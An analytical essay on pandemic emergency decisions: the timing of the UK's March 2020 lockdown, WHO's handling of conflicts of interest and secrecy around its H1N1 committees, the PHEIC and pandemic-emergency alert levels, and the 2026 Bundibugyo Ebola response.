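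The comparison assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown on 16 March as closely as they did on 23 March, after another week of news from Italian and British hospitals, and that the measures would have reduced contact by the same amount. The estimate also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out anyone who would have escaped the virus in the spring but died of it in the winter, before a vaccine reached them.

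A simple calculation gives a larger effect. If infections were doubling every three to four days, as Ferguson told MPs, a week's delay multiplied them by between 3.4 and 5, and acting a week earlier would have prevented 70% to 80% of the deaths. The model's 48% implies slightly less than one doubling in that week. The gap is most likely because people had already started keeping apart after Johnson's request on 16 March, which slowed the virus before the lockdown.

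Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, worked backwards from the dates of deaths and argued that infections had probably started to fall before 23 March. If he is right, voluntary measures had already reversed the epidemic's growth, and a compulsory lockdown would have added less than the Imperial model implies. That would make it harder to say how many of the 23,000 deaths an earlier legal order, as opposed to an earlier request, would have prevented. A week's delay could still have done harm, because stronger action of any kind on 9 or 16 March would have begun when fewer people were infected. Hallett herself thought that voluntary steps before 16 March might have avoided lockdown altogether, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

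Tom Jefferson and Carl Heneghan, one of the dissenting scientists whom Johnson consulted in September 2020, argue that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. They have a point about the wording. Dawn quotes Hallett as writing that "the evidence suggests" the lower toll, but the Inquiry's press release and short summary both use "modelling shows" and give no range. The estimate also comes from the team of a scientist who was advising the government at the time. None of this shows that the number is wrong, and the critics would need a better model or better data to replace it.

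In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025) also complained that governments had acted on scientific assumptions that later proved incorrect, and that Hallett never explored why the advisers had not challenged those assumptions. She did examine SAGE's procedures closely and recommended changes to them. But in her account of the consensus process, she wrote much more about how long agreement took and what the minutes omitted than about how an estimated doubling time of five days or more remained in use into the second half of March.

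### Dividing the delay between data, process and ministers

Ferguson said that ministers had modelling of a lockdown nine days before they imposed one, which means 14 March. SAGE changed its advice on 16 March, seven days before the lockdown. It would be unfair to blame ministers for all seven days, because SAGE had asked for more social distancing as soon as possible but not yet for a compulsory stay-at-home order. On 18 March, the Cabinet Office was still requesting the science on a London lockdown.

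Poor data explain much of the delay in the weeks before 14 March, and a faster committee would have lacked the same case data. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* emphasises limited testing and weak surveillance, which hid the spread of the virus. It also says that by 13 March the true number of cases was clearly several times higher than earlier estimates.

Researchers could separate the effects of data and process by refitting the same models to the data exactly as SPI-M-O had them on, say, 6, 10 and 13 March, without later additions or corrections. If a doubling time of about three days appears in the 10 March data, the modellers missed something they could have seen, but if it appears only around 18 March, the fault lies with testing and reporting. The separate estimates that each university team brought to SPI-M-O would then show whether any team found the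 shorter doubling time early but failed to persuade the others, which would be a real drawback of working by consensus. An outside group would have to do this work, since the original teams have a stake in the answer.

Measuring how much of the delay was due to ministers requires a record of each piece of advice, when it reached them and when they decided. Officials did not properly track requests for advice until the summer of 2020, and much of the March advice was spoken. The delay is easier to measure in the autumn, when testing was far better and the advice was explicit. The Welsh Government was advised on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and began its two-week "firebreak" lockdown 18 days later, on 23 October.

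Even a complete record for March could not prove that Johnson would have locked down earlier if SAGE had given him the right doubling time earlier. In July 2020, four months after the lockdown, Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

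## Secret membership and industry ties at WHO in 2009–10

In 2010, WHO's critics suspected that drug companies had influenced its advice. Their suspicions concerned two groups of experts, which press reports often confused. The first wrote guidance on pandemic flu that WHO published in 2004, five years before H1N1 appeared. The second was the Emergency Committee, which advised Margaret Chan from April 2009 and whose membership was secret. The best evidence of company payments concerned the 2004 authors, whose names were on the document. Arnold Monto, an epidemiologist at the University of Michigan, belonged to both groups.

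### The authors of the 2004 guidance

In October 2002 WHO brought flu experts to Geneva to draw up guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic. Staff from Roche, which makes the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), and from the vaccine maker Aventis Pasteur also attended. The guidelines recommended that countries considering antivirals stockpile them in advance, because supplies were very limited. Many did, and in 2010 billions of dollars' worth of the drugs lay unused in warehouses.

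Cohen and Carter, whose investigation was a joint project of the BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, traced payments to three scientists who had each written an annex to the guidelines:

- Fred Hayden wrote the annex on antivirals. He confirmed that Roche was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time, and that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which makes the rival drug zanamivir, had paid him until 2002.
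- Monto wrote the annex on vaccines. Between 2000 and 2004 he declared fees and research support from Roche and GSK, and research funding from a third company, ViroPharma.
- Karl Nicholson wrote the annex on pandemic influenza. He had declared travel costs and fees from Roche and GSK, and said that his financial relations with Roche ended in 2001.

Monto and Nicholson had declared their industry ties in medical journals, and all three scientists said that WHO required declarations from people who attended its meetings. But WHO left the ties out of the published guidelines, and Chan's office later refused to release their declaration forms. Under WHO rules in place since 2003, an expert with a conflict of interest might have to stay out of a discussion. Cohen and Carter asked WHO how it had applied these rules and got no answer. According to CIDRAP, WHO said a week after the article appeared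 that it had reviewed every form in 2002 and regretted not publishing a summary.

The investigation did not show that the payments changed the guidelines. Michael Osterholm, CIDRAP's director, pointed out that 22 scientists and health officials had contributed to them, out of concern about the deadly H5N1 bird flu. He thought it naive to suppose that three people had controlled the result. But he also said he could think of nobody who knew more about flu antivirals than Hayden. Hayden's expertise is a good reason to consult him, but it also makes it more likely that the others deferred to him.

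The evidence for the drugs was thin, so advice about them depended more on experts' judgement. Hayden was a main author of a Roche-sponsored study that reported that oseltamivir cut hospital admissions for flu by 60%. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, later could not verify the figure. Pekka Kurki, who helped assess oseltamivir for the European regulator, said the trials showed clear but unimpressive benefits and did not demonstrate an effect on serious complications.

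Regulators nevertheless approved both drugs. Michael Elashoff, then a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, told the BMJ that the agency's advisory committee had voted 13 to 4 against zanamivir in 1999, but that managers overruled it because they wanted a drug on the market in case of a pandemic. If he is right, fear of a pandemic was enough to make officials favour a weak drug, and WHO's experts might have recommended stockpiling even without payment from Roche.

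### Why WHO kept the Emergency Committee's names secret

When WHO set up the committee, it debated whether to name the members. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown that a health emergency can do great economic damage, and WHO concluded that companies or governments might lobby the experts. It decided to follow its usual practice of releasing names once a group had finished its work, which in this case took sixteen months.

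John Mackenzie, the committee's chair, had worked with WHO during SARS. He told Fineberg's committee that pressure had come from drug companies, makers of diagnostic tests and governments, and he called anonymity "absolutely essential".

Anonymity gave less protection than he hoped, since it did more to keep the members' names from the public than from companies. At the time, the roster from which WHO picks the members held about 160 experts. Cohen and Carter found roughly fifteen flu specialists on it, emailed them, and confirmed that Monto, John Wood and Masato Tashiro were on the committee. Monto's biography on a professional society's website already listed his membership. A vaccine company could have done the same search, probably faster, because it would have known the leading flu researchers and might have employed some of them.

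The secrecy also caused trouble for other advisers. WHO's permanent advisory group on vaccines published its members' names and summaries of their interests. Its chair, David Salisbury, said that people assumed his group had advised on the pandemic alert, and that journalists subjected its members to unfair personal abuse. He thought WHO should keep advisers' names confidential when disclosure might endanger them, as with bioterrorism, but he did not think this applied to flu.

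Chan had told the BMJ that the members welcomed anonymity. Fineberg's committee later asked them about this by email. There were fifteen members and one adviser, which probably explains the BMJ's count of sixteen. Eight members and the adviser replied, and five of the nine said WHO should disclose the names. Some of them may have changed their minds after a year of accusations, since they argued partly that the secrecy had damaged WHO's reputation. Mackenzie and three others still opposed disclosure.

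### Paul Flynn's inquiry for the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights body, separate from the European Union, and had 47 member countries in 2010. National politicians sit in its Parliamentary Assembly. In December 2009 one of them, the German doctor Wolfgang Wodarg, introduced a motion titled "Faked pandemics". The Assembly's health committee asked Paul Flynn, a British Labour MP, to investigate. He held two public hearings and visited WHO's headquarters. The committee approved his report on 4 June 2010, the day after the BMJ published its investigation online.

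Flynn (2010), in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, accused WHO and European governments of wasting large sums of public money and frightening people without good reason. He wrote that poor transparency had raised concerns about "possible influence" by industry, but did not claim to have proved any. He wanted health authorities to publish every adviser's interests and to exclude anyone with a conflict from sensitive decisions. He also suggested a public fund for independent research and advice, which drug companies might have to pay for.

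The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) records that the full Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 June. Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010) reports that 60 of the 62 votes cast were in favour. The vote showed how widely European politicians distrusted WHO's secrecy, but it added no evidence of wrongdoing. WHO had refused to give Flynn the members' names or interests, so he could not check whether they had ties to vaccine makers.

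Flynn went further in public than in his report. He told a press conference that H1N1 was "a pandemic that never really was". On his blog he wrote that he and Fiona Godlee, the BMJ's editor, had "just avoided saying it was the Pharmas that did it".

### Whether the declaration triggered the vaccine contracts

Flynn reported that several European countries had "sleeping contracts" with vaccine makers, which would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. Cohen and Carter wrote that Chan's declaration on 11 June 2009 triggered the contracts. They asked whether the companies, which had invested about $4 billion in the vaccine, had supporters on the Emergency Committee who pressed for the declaration.

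In *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*, published in *Nature*, Butler reported that the UK, France, Belgium, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland had all placed large orders weeks before 11 June. On 22 May the United States ordered $649 million of antigen, the vaccine's active ingredient, and $283 million of adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response. When Butler put this to Cohen and Carter, they answered, "You are absolutely right."

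The declaration in June could not have caused these orders, but the Emergency Committee's earlier advice may have encouraged them. By the end of April the committee had met, and Chan had declared an international emergency and raised WHO's pandemic alert twice. Governments that ordered vaccine in May knew this. Butler therefore went too far in concluding that the committee could not have influenced the orders in any way.

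Fineberg's committee accepted that the 11 June declaration would trigger some of the manufacturers' advance-purchase agreements. The charge is therefore true of some contracts, though not of many of the largest orders. A list of every contract, with its date and the event that activated it, would show how much money depended on the declaration.

The timing is also evidence against a plot to help the manufacturers. A committee with that aim would have wanted an early declaration, but WHO waited after several governments pleaded with it at the World Health Assembly in May 2009 to hold off until there was firmer evidence of spread. Some of the Emergency Committee members who answered the email survey thought the declaration had come too late, and none thought it premature. Their answers are weak evidence on their own because they were judging their own work, but they are consistent with the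 public record of the delay.

Much of the wasted money came from ordering two doses of vaccine per person. France ordered 94 million doses, cancelled 50 million and still had tens of millions left as their expiry date approached, according to *Possible WHO-Industry Conflict Of Interest On Pandemic Flu Under Investigation* (Mara, 2010). Flynn found that some countries had bought a second dose per person, doubling their orders, because manufacturers recommended it. If so, companies influenced purchases by advising governments directly, without needing anyone on WHO's committee.

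Luc Hessel, who spoke for European vaccine makers at Flynn's first hearing, defended contracts signed in advance. He said they spared governments a difficult negotiation in the middle of an emergency, according to CIDRAP. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug policy at the University of British Columbia, objected to letting a WHO declaration activate the contracts. Such a trigger gives anyone with an interest in vaccine sales a reason to try to influence the declaration. Governments could remove much of that incentive by writing contracts that take effect when the governments themselves decide.

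### What WHO disclosed in August 2010

When Chan ended the emergency on 10 August 2010, WHO put the members' names and affiliations on its website, as Healio's *WHO reveals names of H1N1 emergency committee* (2010) reported. It also published the relevant interests declared by five of the fifteen members and by the adviser, the Imperial College modeller Neil Ferguson. The table lists the entries from WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*.

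| Expert | Declared interest | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Monto | Consultancies for GSK, Novartis, Roche, Baxter and Sanofi, each worth under $10,000 | Monto |
| Arnold Monto | Sanofi Pasteur grant for a vaccine trial in 2007–08 | His university research unit |
| Neil Ferguson (adviser) | Consultancies for Roche, Novartis and GSK Biologicals, which ended in 2007 and paid under $7,000 that year | Ferguson |
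| Nancy Cox | Funding from the international drug industry federation for work on flu vaccines and viruses | Her unit at the CDC |
| John Wood | Contract research for Sanofi Pasteur, CSL, Novartis, Powdermed and the industry federation | His unit at a UK public institute that tests vaccines |
| Maria Zambon | Contract work for vaccine makers including Sanofi, Novartis, CSL, Baxter and GSK | The UK Health Protection Agency centre where she worked |
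| Claude Thibeault | Medical consultant to the International Air Transport Association since 2004 | Not stated |

WHO decided that none of these interests justified excluding anyone from any part of the committee's work. It said it had told the other members about the interests.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *WHO swine flu advisors declare links to drug companies* (2010) reported that four further experts, in addition to Monto, had received financial support from the industry. That wording obscures an important difference between payments to laboratories and personal fees. Cox, Wood and Zambon ran public laboratories that did paid work for vaccine makers, and the money went to the laboratories. Only Monto and Ferguson had declared personal fees from drug companies, and Ferguson's had ended two years before the pandemic. Cohen and Carter had found that GSK paid Monto $3,000 in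 speaker's fees in 2009, in a period that overlapped with the committee's work.

Thibeault's post attracted less notice, although it was more relevant to what the committee recommended. The committee had no mandate to advise on whether manufacturers should produce a vaccine, but it repeatedly advised on travel. From 27 April 2009, WHO told countries not to close their borders or restrict international traffic, which was also what airlines wanted. There is no sign that Thibeault's position affected this advice. The Regulations discourage unnecessary limits on travel, and WHO had deliberately looked for members who understood aviation. But governments weighing the advice in 2009 had no way of knowing that a committee member worked for the airlines' trade body.

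### How Fineberg's committee investigated

Chan proposed an outside review in January 2010. WHO's Executive Board agreed, and Fineberg's committee began work in April. Critics immediately questioned its independence. Cohen and Carter reported that 13 of its 29 members were on the roster from which WHO had chosen the Emergency Committee, and that Mackenzie himself was one of the reviewers. They suggested critics might find this "somewhat incestuous".

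Mackenzie resigned during the review and gave evidence as a witness. He was one of four people who left, according to WHO's *IHR Review Committee Members* (2011), which lists the 25 who remained. The objection about the roster is weak by itself, since WHO openly used the roster and its other expert committees to find reviewers. A better objection is that many members had helped run their own countries' responses to H1N1, and people who had made similar decisions under the same uncertainty were likely to sympathise with WHO. Martin Cetron had led the CDC's work at international borders, Arlene King had directed the response in Ontario, and Fineberg had informally advised the US government. But Fineberg had also co-written *The Epidemic that Never Was*, a book on the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, so he knew from earlier research how officials can overreact.

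The committee worked much more openly than the one it was judging. WHO published its members' names before the first meeting, and reporters could attend its hearings, though not its private deliberations. The committee heard from critics, including Flynn, Godlee and Tom Jefferson, and from Roche, Novartis, GSK and Sanofi Pasteur. WHO gave it unrestricted access to internal documents, and members signed non-disclosure agreements to read confidential legal papers. The committee released its draft conclusions for comment before its final meeting.

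The review committee found no evidence of malfeasance or that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions. It thought the more likely explanation was that public health officials are trained to prevent deaths and prefer to err on the side of safety. Saez (2011), in *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic*, quotes Fineberg as cautioning that "it is impossible to prove a negative."

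Interviews and internal files are a fairly good way to detect a direct approach, such as a company urging a committee member to support a declaration, but a poor way to detect gradual influence, such as scientists coming to share a manufacturer's confidence in a drug after working with the company for years. The finding is therefore strong evidence against the conspiracy some critics alleged, but weaker evidence that industry ties did not influence guidance such as Hayden's annex.

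The committee was much more critical of WHO's secrecy. It understood why WHO wanted to protect the members, but concluded that WHO should have named them from the outset. It also found that WHO lacked adequate procedures for handling conflicts of interest and had not dealt with members' declarations promptly. It noted that before August 2010, critics had assumed the worst about members' ties to industry.

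WHO made matters worse by answering slowly. Accusations that it was rushing to declare a pandemic to benefit industry appeared in the press in July 2009, but WHO did not reply until 3 December. It was also reluctant to admit real mistakes, including the secrecy and its unannounced edits to web pages describing a pandemic. Fineberg's committee thought this reluctance had made it harder for WHO to rebut the false accusations.

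The committee recommended that WHO publish each member's identity, background and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them. The public could then comment during a probationary period. Members would already be serving during this period, so the procedure would not delay the first meeting. The committee also recommended that WHO set clear standards for disqualifying people and for making exceptions, and that it appoint an ethics officer. Discussions would stay private so that members could speak frankly, but the committee reasoned that this privacy gives the public a stronger claim to know how WHO chose the experts.

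### Whether experts with industry ties should advise at all

Fineberg told the BMJ that disclosing a conflict of interest is sometimes sufficient for a journal article but not for expert judgement that shapes policy. Mintzes wanted nobody with financial ties to a manufacturer on a committee that writes guidelines. She would let such experts give evidence to the committee but not take part in its decisions.

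Nicholson and Osterholm objected that excluding researchers who had worked with drug companies would deprive WHO of the people who knew most. Osterholm said it would exclude "the universe of expertise". Few researchers had specialised in flu antivirals, and most of them had at some point worked with the companies that made the drugs.

The August 2010 list gives a rough idea of whom the Emergency Committee would have lost under stricter rules on industry ties. A rule against current personal payments from drug companies would have removed one of its fifteen members, Monto. A rule that also covered payments to an expert's employer would have removed Cox, Wood and Zambon too, and with them three public laboratories that have to deal with vaccine makers as part of their ordinary duties. The narrower rule seems worth the loss of one member.

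Even a narrow rule might have excluded the best-informed author from writing the 2004 antivirals annex, and Mintzes's arrangement suits that case better. Under it, Hayden could have presented the trial results and answered questions, while someone without ties to Roche or GSK wrote the advice on stockpiling.

### Disclosure for COVID-19 and under the current rules

WHO had changed its practice by the COVID-19 pandemic, when it published the names of its Emergency Committee members while the committee was still meeting. Didier Houssin chaired the committee, whose discussions remained confidential. According to WHO's statements after later meetings, an ethics officer explained the rules on declaring interests, and WHO then asked each member present about conflicts and identified none.

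WHO therefore adopted at least two of the proposals, early publication of names and an ethics officer. But an assurance that nobody has a conflict is less informative than the August 2010 list, which described each tie. Readers who thought WHO was wrong to dismiss Monto's consultancies could use those details to explain why.

In 2009 WHO withheld the names of Emergency Committee members by custom. The Regulations as amended in 2024 require the Director-General to tell governments who sits on an Emergency Committee when sending them its views. They do not require the same disclosure of members' financial interests, which WHO handles under its general rules for expert advisers.

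## When and how to raise the alarm

An Emergency Committee has to judge how much evidence justifies an alarm. In 2009 WHO used both a yes-or-no declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and a six-phase scale for influenza. The scale did not cover coronaviruses, so in January 2020 the committee could only advise for or against declaring a PHEIC, and some members wanted a level in between. Governments have since added a second level of alarm, but it is above the PHEIC, not below it as those members wanted.

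### The six influenza phases

| Phase | What WHO had to observe | Date in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flu viruses circulate in animals, but none has infected people | |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people | |
| 3 | People fall ill in scattered cases or small clusters, without sustained spread between them | Already in force because of H5N1 bird flu |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community | 27 April |
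| 5 | It does so in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions | 29 April |
| 6 | It also does so in a country in a second region | 11 June |

From phase 4 upwards, each step depended on where the virus was spreading, not on how ill it made people. A virus that gave most patients a few days of fever could therefore reach phase 6 as easily as one that killed a tenth of them.

Governments had tied their pandemic plans to WHO's phases. WHO's 2011 review lists fear of H5N1, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, among the main influences on that planning. According to *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, a summary by the European Union's disease control agency (ECDC), countries had generally planned for a severe pandemic and left themselves little flexibility. Many had no plan for a milder virus when H1N1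 reached phase 6.

The detailed scale did not prevent arguments about timing either. By mid-May 2009 the virus was spreading among school pupils in Kobe and Osaka who had not been abroad. On a plain reading, this met the criteria for phase 6, since Japan and North America are in different WHO regions. WHO moved to phase 6 nearly four weeks later, after governments at the World Health Assembly had pleaded for delay.

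### The wording WHO removed

For years, a WHO web page had described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". In early May 2009, WHO removed the phrase after a CNN reporter asked how it fitted the new virus. Critics concluded that WHO had changed the definition so that a mild virus could qualify. Some thought it did this to help vaccine makers, though Fineberg's committee found no evidence of industry influence.

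WHO replied that the web page had never been its formal definition, which was the one in the phases. Chan added in 2010 that WHO had finished the guidance containing the phases in February 2009, before anyone knew of the new virus. Laboratories identified the virus in April, so WHO could not have written the guidance to suit it. But readers could not tell that a description on WHO's website was not the definition, and most people take "pandemic" to mean a catastrophe. Fineberg's committee accepted that WHO had been trying to make its documents consistent, but criticised it for doing so without notice or explanation.

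WHO's more practical problem was that it had no agreed way to measure severity. Fineberg's committee advised it to keep defining a pandemic by spread and to report severity separately. This makes sense because laboratories can show within weeks that a virus has reached a second continent, but the death rate stays uncertain for months. A definition that required many deaths would have forced WHO to wait for them. ECDC reports that the committee wanted WHO and its member states to develop severity measures and use them on seasonal flu. Countries would then have practice with the measures, and a normal year to compare with, when a new virus arrived.

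The committee also found that the scale had more phases than distinct responses, and suggested using three: baseline, alert and pandemic. In 2013 WHO cut the phases to four and told governments to act on their own risk assessments instead of automatically responding to each change in WHO's phase.

### The legal test for a PHEIC

The Regulations set different tests for countries and the Director-General. A country must answer four questions about an outbreak: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, is it likely to spread across borders, and is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO. The bar is deliberately low because a notification only starts an investigation.

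The Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which the Regulations define as an extraordinary event that risks spreading internationally and may require a coordinated response. The definition sets no threshold for cases, deaths or countries affected, and the Regulations do not explain "extraordinary". Committee members can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the event qualifies.

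WHO has used the PHEIC label for very different events. It declared the spread of polio a PHEIC on 5 May 2014, and its polio committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency status*. Polio probably does need the coordination, but after twelve years a health minister would have trouble seeing it as extraordinary. In January 2020, a minister could not have known from the label alone whether the new coronavirus was more like polio or more like the influenza of 1918.

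### The committee's split in January 2020

When the Emergency Committee met on 22 January 2020, China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. A few travellers had carried the virus abroad. The members knew that it passed between people, but not how easily. Didier Houssin, the chair, said afterwards that they had split about evenly. Tedros asked them to continue on 23 January. The Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, that day, but the committee remained divided.

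Several members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC because the choice was "restrictive and binary". They evidently believed that the outbreak warranted some warning but found the only one available too strong. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert, which could better reflect an outbreak's severity and what countries needed to do.

On 30 January, they met again and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC. China now had 7,711 confirmed cases, about fourteen times as many as eight days earlier, though some of the increase came from wider testing. The virus had also begun to spread between people in at least three other countries, which was much stronger evidence of international risk than a few sick travellers.

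In 2021 these decisions were examined by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led at the request of WHO's member states. The Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the legal test by 22 January, which would mean that the committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by eight days. It was more troubled by what happened after the declaration. Most governments waited to see what the virus would do, and the Panel called February 2020 a "lost month". WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the declaration, but by then the word had no legal effect.

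It is unclear whether governments reacted weakly because the alarm was not strong enough. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) points out that a PHEIC was the highest alarm that international law then allowed. Governments had already seen five of them since 2009. Many reacted much more strongly in March, when WHO used the word "pandemic", but by then they had also seen Italian hospitals fill up, and nobody can separate the two effects.

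Governments had graded warnings in January, but these did not help much. WHO rated the risk as very high in China and high for the rest of the world, but its reports of 23 to 25 January mistakenly gave the global risk as "moderate", and it had to correct them. In the UK, the four chief medical officers raised their rating of the risk to the public from low to moderate on the day of WHO's declaration. A minister who read "moderate" could reasonably have thought there was time.

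### The divided vote on mpox

In the spring of 2022 mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores, began to spread in countries where it had been rare, mostly among men who have sex with men. The Emergency Committee advised against declaring a PHEIC in June, when WHO knew of about 3,000 cases. By the committee's second meeting, on 21 July, WHO had counted nearly 16,000 cases and five deaths in some 75 countries and territories. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later and said he had had to act as a tie-breaker.

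The committee's nine-to-six vote is a majority, but it does not bind the Director-General. The vote is more useful as information than as a decision, and its meaning depends on what the members disagreed about.

In January 2020, members of the WHO Emergency Committee on COVID-19 disagreed mainly about how far and how easily the virus had spread. Another week of data settled the matter, so a split of that kind is a reason to meet again soon. In July 2022, when the mpox committee was split, both sides had much the same figures. Supporters argued that the outbreak plainly met the definition of an emergency and that a declaration would bring money and attention before the virus became permanently established in new populations. Opponents replied that few patients became seriously ill, that cases in some countries might be levelling off, and that an alarm could increase the stigma against gay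 and bisexual men and keep them away from clinics. More case reports would not have resolved most of this disagreement, because it required weighing benefits against harms. The International Health Regulations give that task to the Director-General.

WHO published the arguments on both sides. Governments could see that the opponents accepted that the outbreak was real but worried about the effects of an alarm, which they could not have learned from the vote alone.

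Reported cases peaked within weeks of the declaration, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. This does not show which side was right. The opponents had noticed signs of a slowdown, but men at risk had also changed their behaviour and queued for vaccines, and the declaration may have encouraged some of them. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* records a second mpox PHEIC from August 2024 to September 2025, after a new upsurge.

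### The "pandemic emergency"

When COVID-19 emerged, the Regulations had no definition of a pandemic, and WHO and its members were slow to respond, according to Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. The higher level of alarm that governments adopted on 1 June 2024, in force for most countries since September 2025, addresses this. The text of the amendments, which the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces, defines a pandemic emergency as a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

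- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The second condition restores some of what WHO removed from its web page in 2009, since a virus that spreads everywhere without overwhelming hospitals does not qualify. H1N1 might have met this condition in late April 2009, when most of the available data were Mexican hospital figures, but probably not by June, when Chan expected a moderate pandemic. The words "high risk" allow an early declaration, but also the kind of argument that divided the committee in January 2020.

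The Director-General first decides whether an event is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The second decision changes little under the Regulations, because WHO's duty to issue temporary recommendations and its new duty to help countries get fair access to vaccines, medicines and tests both begin with any PHEIC. The higher level would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that governments adopted in May 2025 and still have to ratify. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of their vaccine production. Companies and governments would therefore have a strong interest in the decision, as they did in 2009 because of the sleeping contracts.

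The committee that split in January 2020 had asked for a lower level of alert. Governments considered and rejected one, an "early action alert" for outbreaks that need a response but fall short of a PHEIC. The amendment they adopted therefore addresses the slow reaction of February 2020 more than the committee's hesitation in January. It could still reduce such hesitation indirectly, if members find a PHEIC easier to recommend now that it is no longer the strongest alarm.

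Eleven countries rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation that developing countries set up, calls the rejections misguided and attributes them mainly to concern for national sovereignty. That explanation fits Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. The other seven said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. It is unclear what legal effect the Director-General's declaration of a pandemic emergency would have for a country that has not accepted the new level.

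### The Ebola alarm of May 2026

The first major test of the new level was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus with no approved vaccine or treatment. Laboratories confirmed it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 15 May 2026, according to WHO's African office. Two days later, Tedros declared a PHEIC but decided it was not a pandemic emergency.

Tedros declared the PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, which no Director-General had done before, as he told reporters in remarks published by WHO (2026). The Regulations allow this if the affected countries agree that the event is a PHEIC, because the Director-General then needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee must also advise on the declaration. The committee met on 19 May and supported both of Tedros's decisions.

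WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) sets out how Tedros applied the three-part test. Congo had only eight confirmed cases, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, health workers were dying, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital within a day. Tedros took these as signs that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected. In January 2020, half the committee had treated similar gaps in the data as a reason to wait. WHO later corrected one detail of the statement, explaining in a note that a patient reported as a confirmed case in Kinshasa had since tested negative, but the decision had not depended on that patient.

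WHO used a graded scale alongside the yes-or-no alarm. On 22 May it rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives separate recommendations for the affected countries, their neighbours and the rest of the world. A health minister in Rwanda would have learned more from these than from either formal label.

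The alarm over the Ebola epidemic was raised quickly, but the epidemic still became a disaster. Much of the delay came before WHO knew of the outbreak. The first known patient was a nurse who fell ill in Bunia on 24 April, according to Liu (2026), in *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu*, and the tests available locally could detect only a different species of Ebola virus. Genetic evidence later suggested that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, so it had spread undetected for about three months before the two days of deliberation over the alarm.

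The response then fell short. The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) counted more than 5,500 confirmed infections and 2,640 deaths by 22 August, and called this the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record. Donors had pledged $1.3 billion, but the joint tracker kept by WHO and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, showed that $333 million had been paid out. Patient care needed $66.5 million and had received about $750,000. The tracker left out American money, so the true shortfall may have been smaller, but health workers were reporting that they had not been paid.

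Uganda and Congo received the same alarm on the same day, but their outbreaks then diverged. By August Uganda had controlled its outbreak, with no new cases since 16 July, but WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) described the epidemic's growth in Congo as "of grave concern". By 24 November Congo had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Uganda had far fewer cases to trace, and Congo was fighting the virus during a war.

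Adding a level above the PHEIC may also have made a PHEIC sound less serious. Health Policy Watch, a news site, described the PHEIC in May as WHO's "second-highest level of alert". A PHEIC was the highest level when WHO declared one for Ebola in 2014 and for COVID-19 in 2020. Nobody has shown that the lower ranking discouraged donors.

### The cost of a false alarm and of a late one

Let *F* be the harm done by a false alarm, *L* the harm done by failing to raise a justified alarm in time, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*). If a late alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, advisers should raise the alarm at a probability of 10%. About nine in ten alarms raised at that probability will be false, even if the advisers estimate the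 probability correctly.

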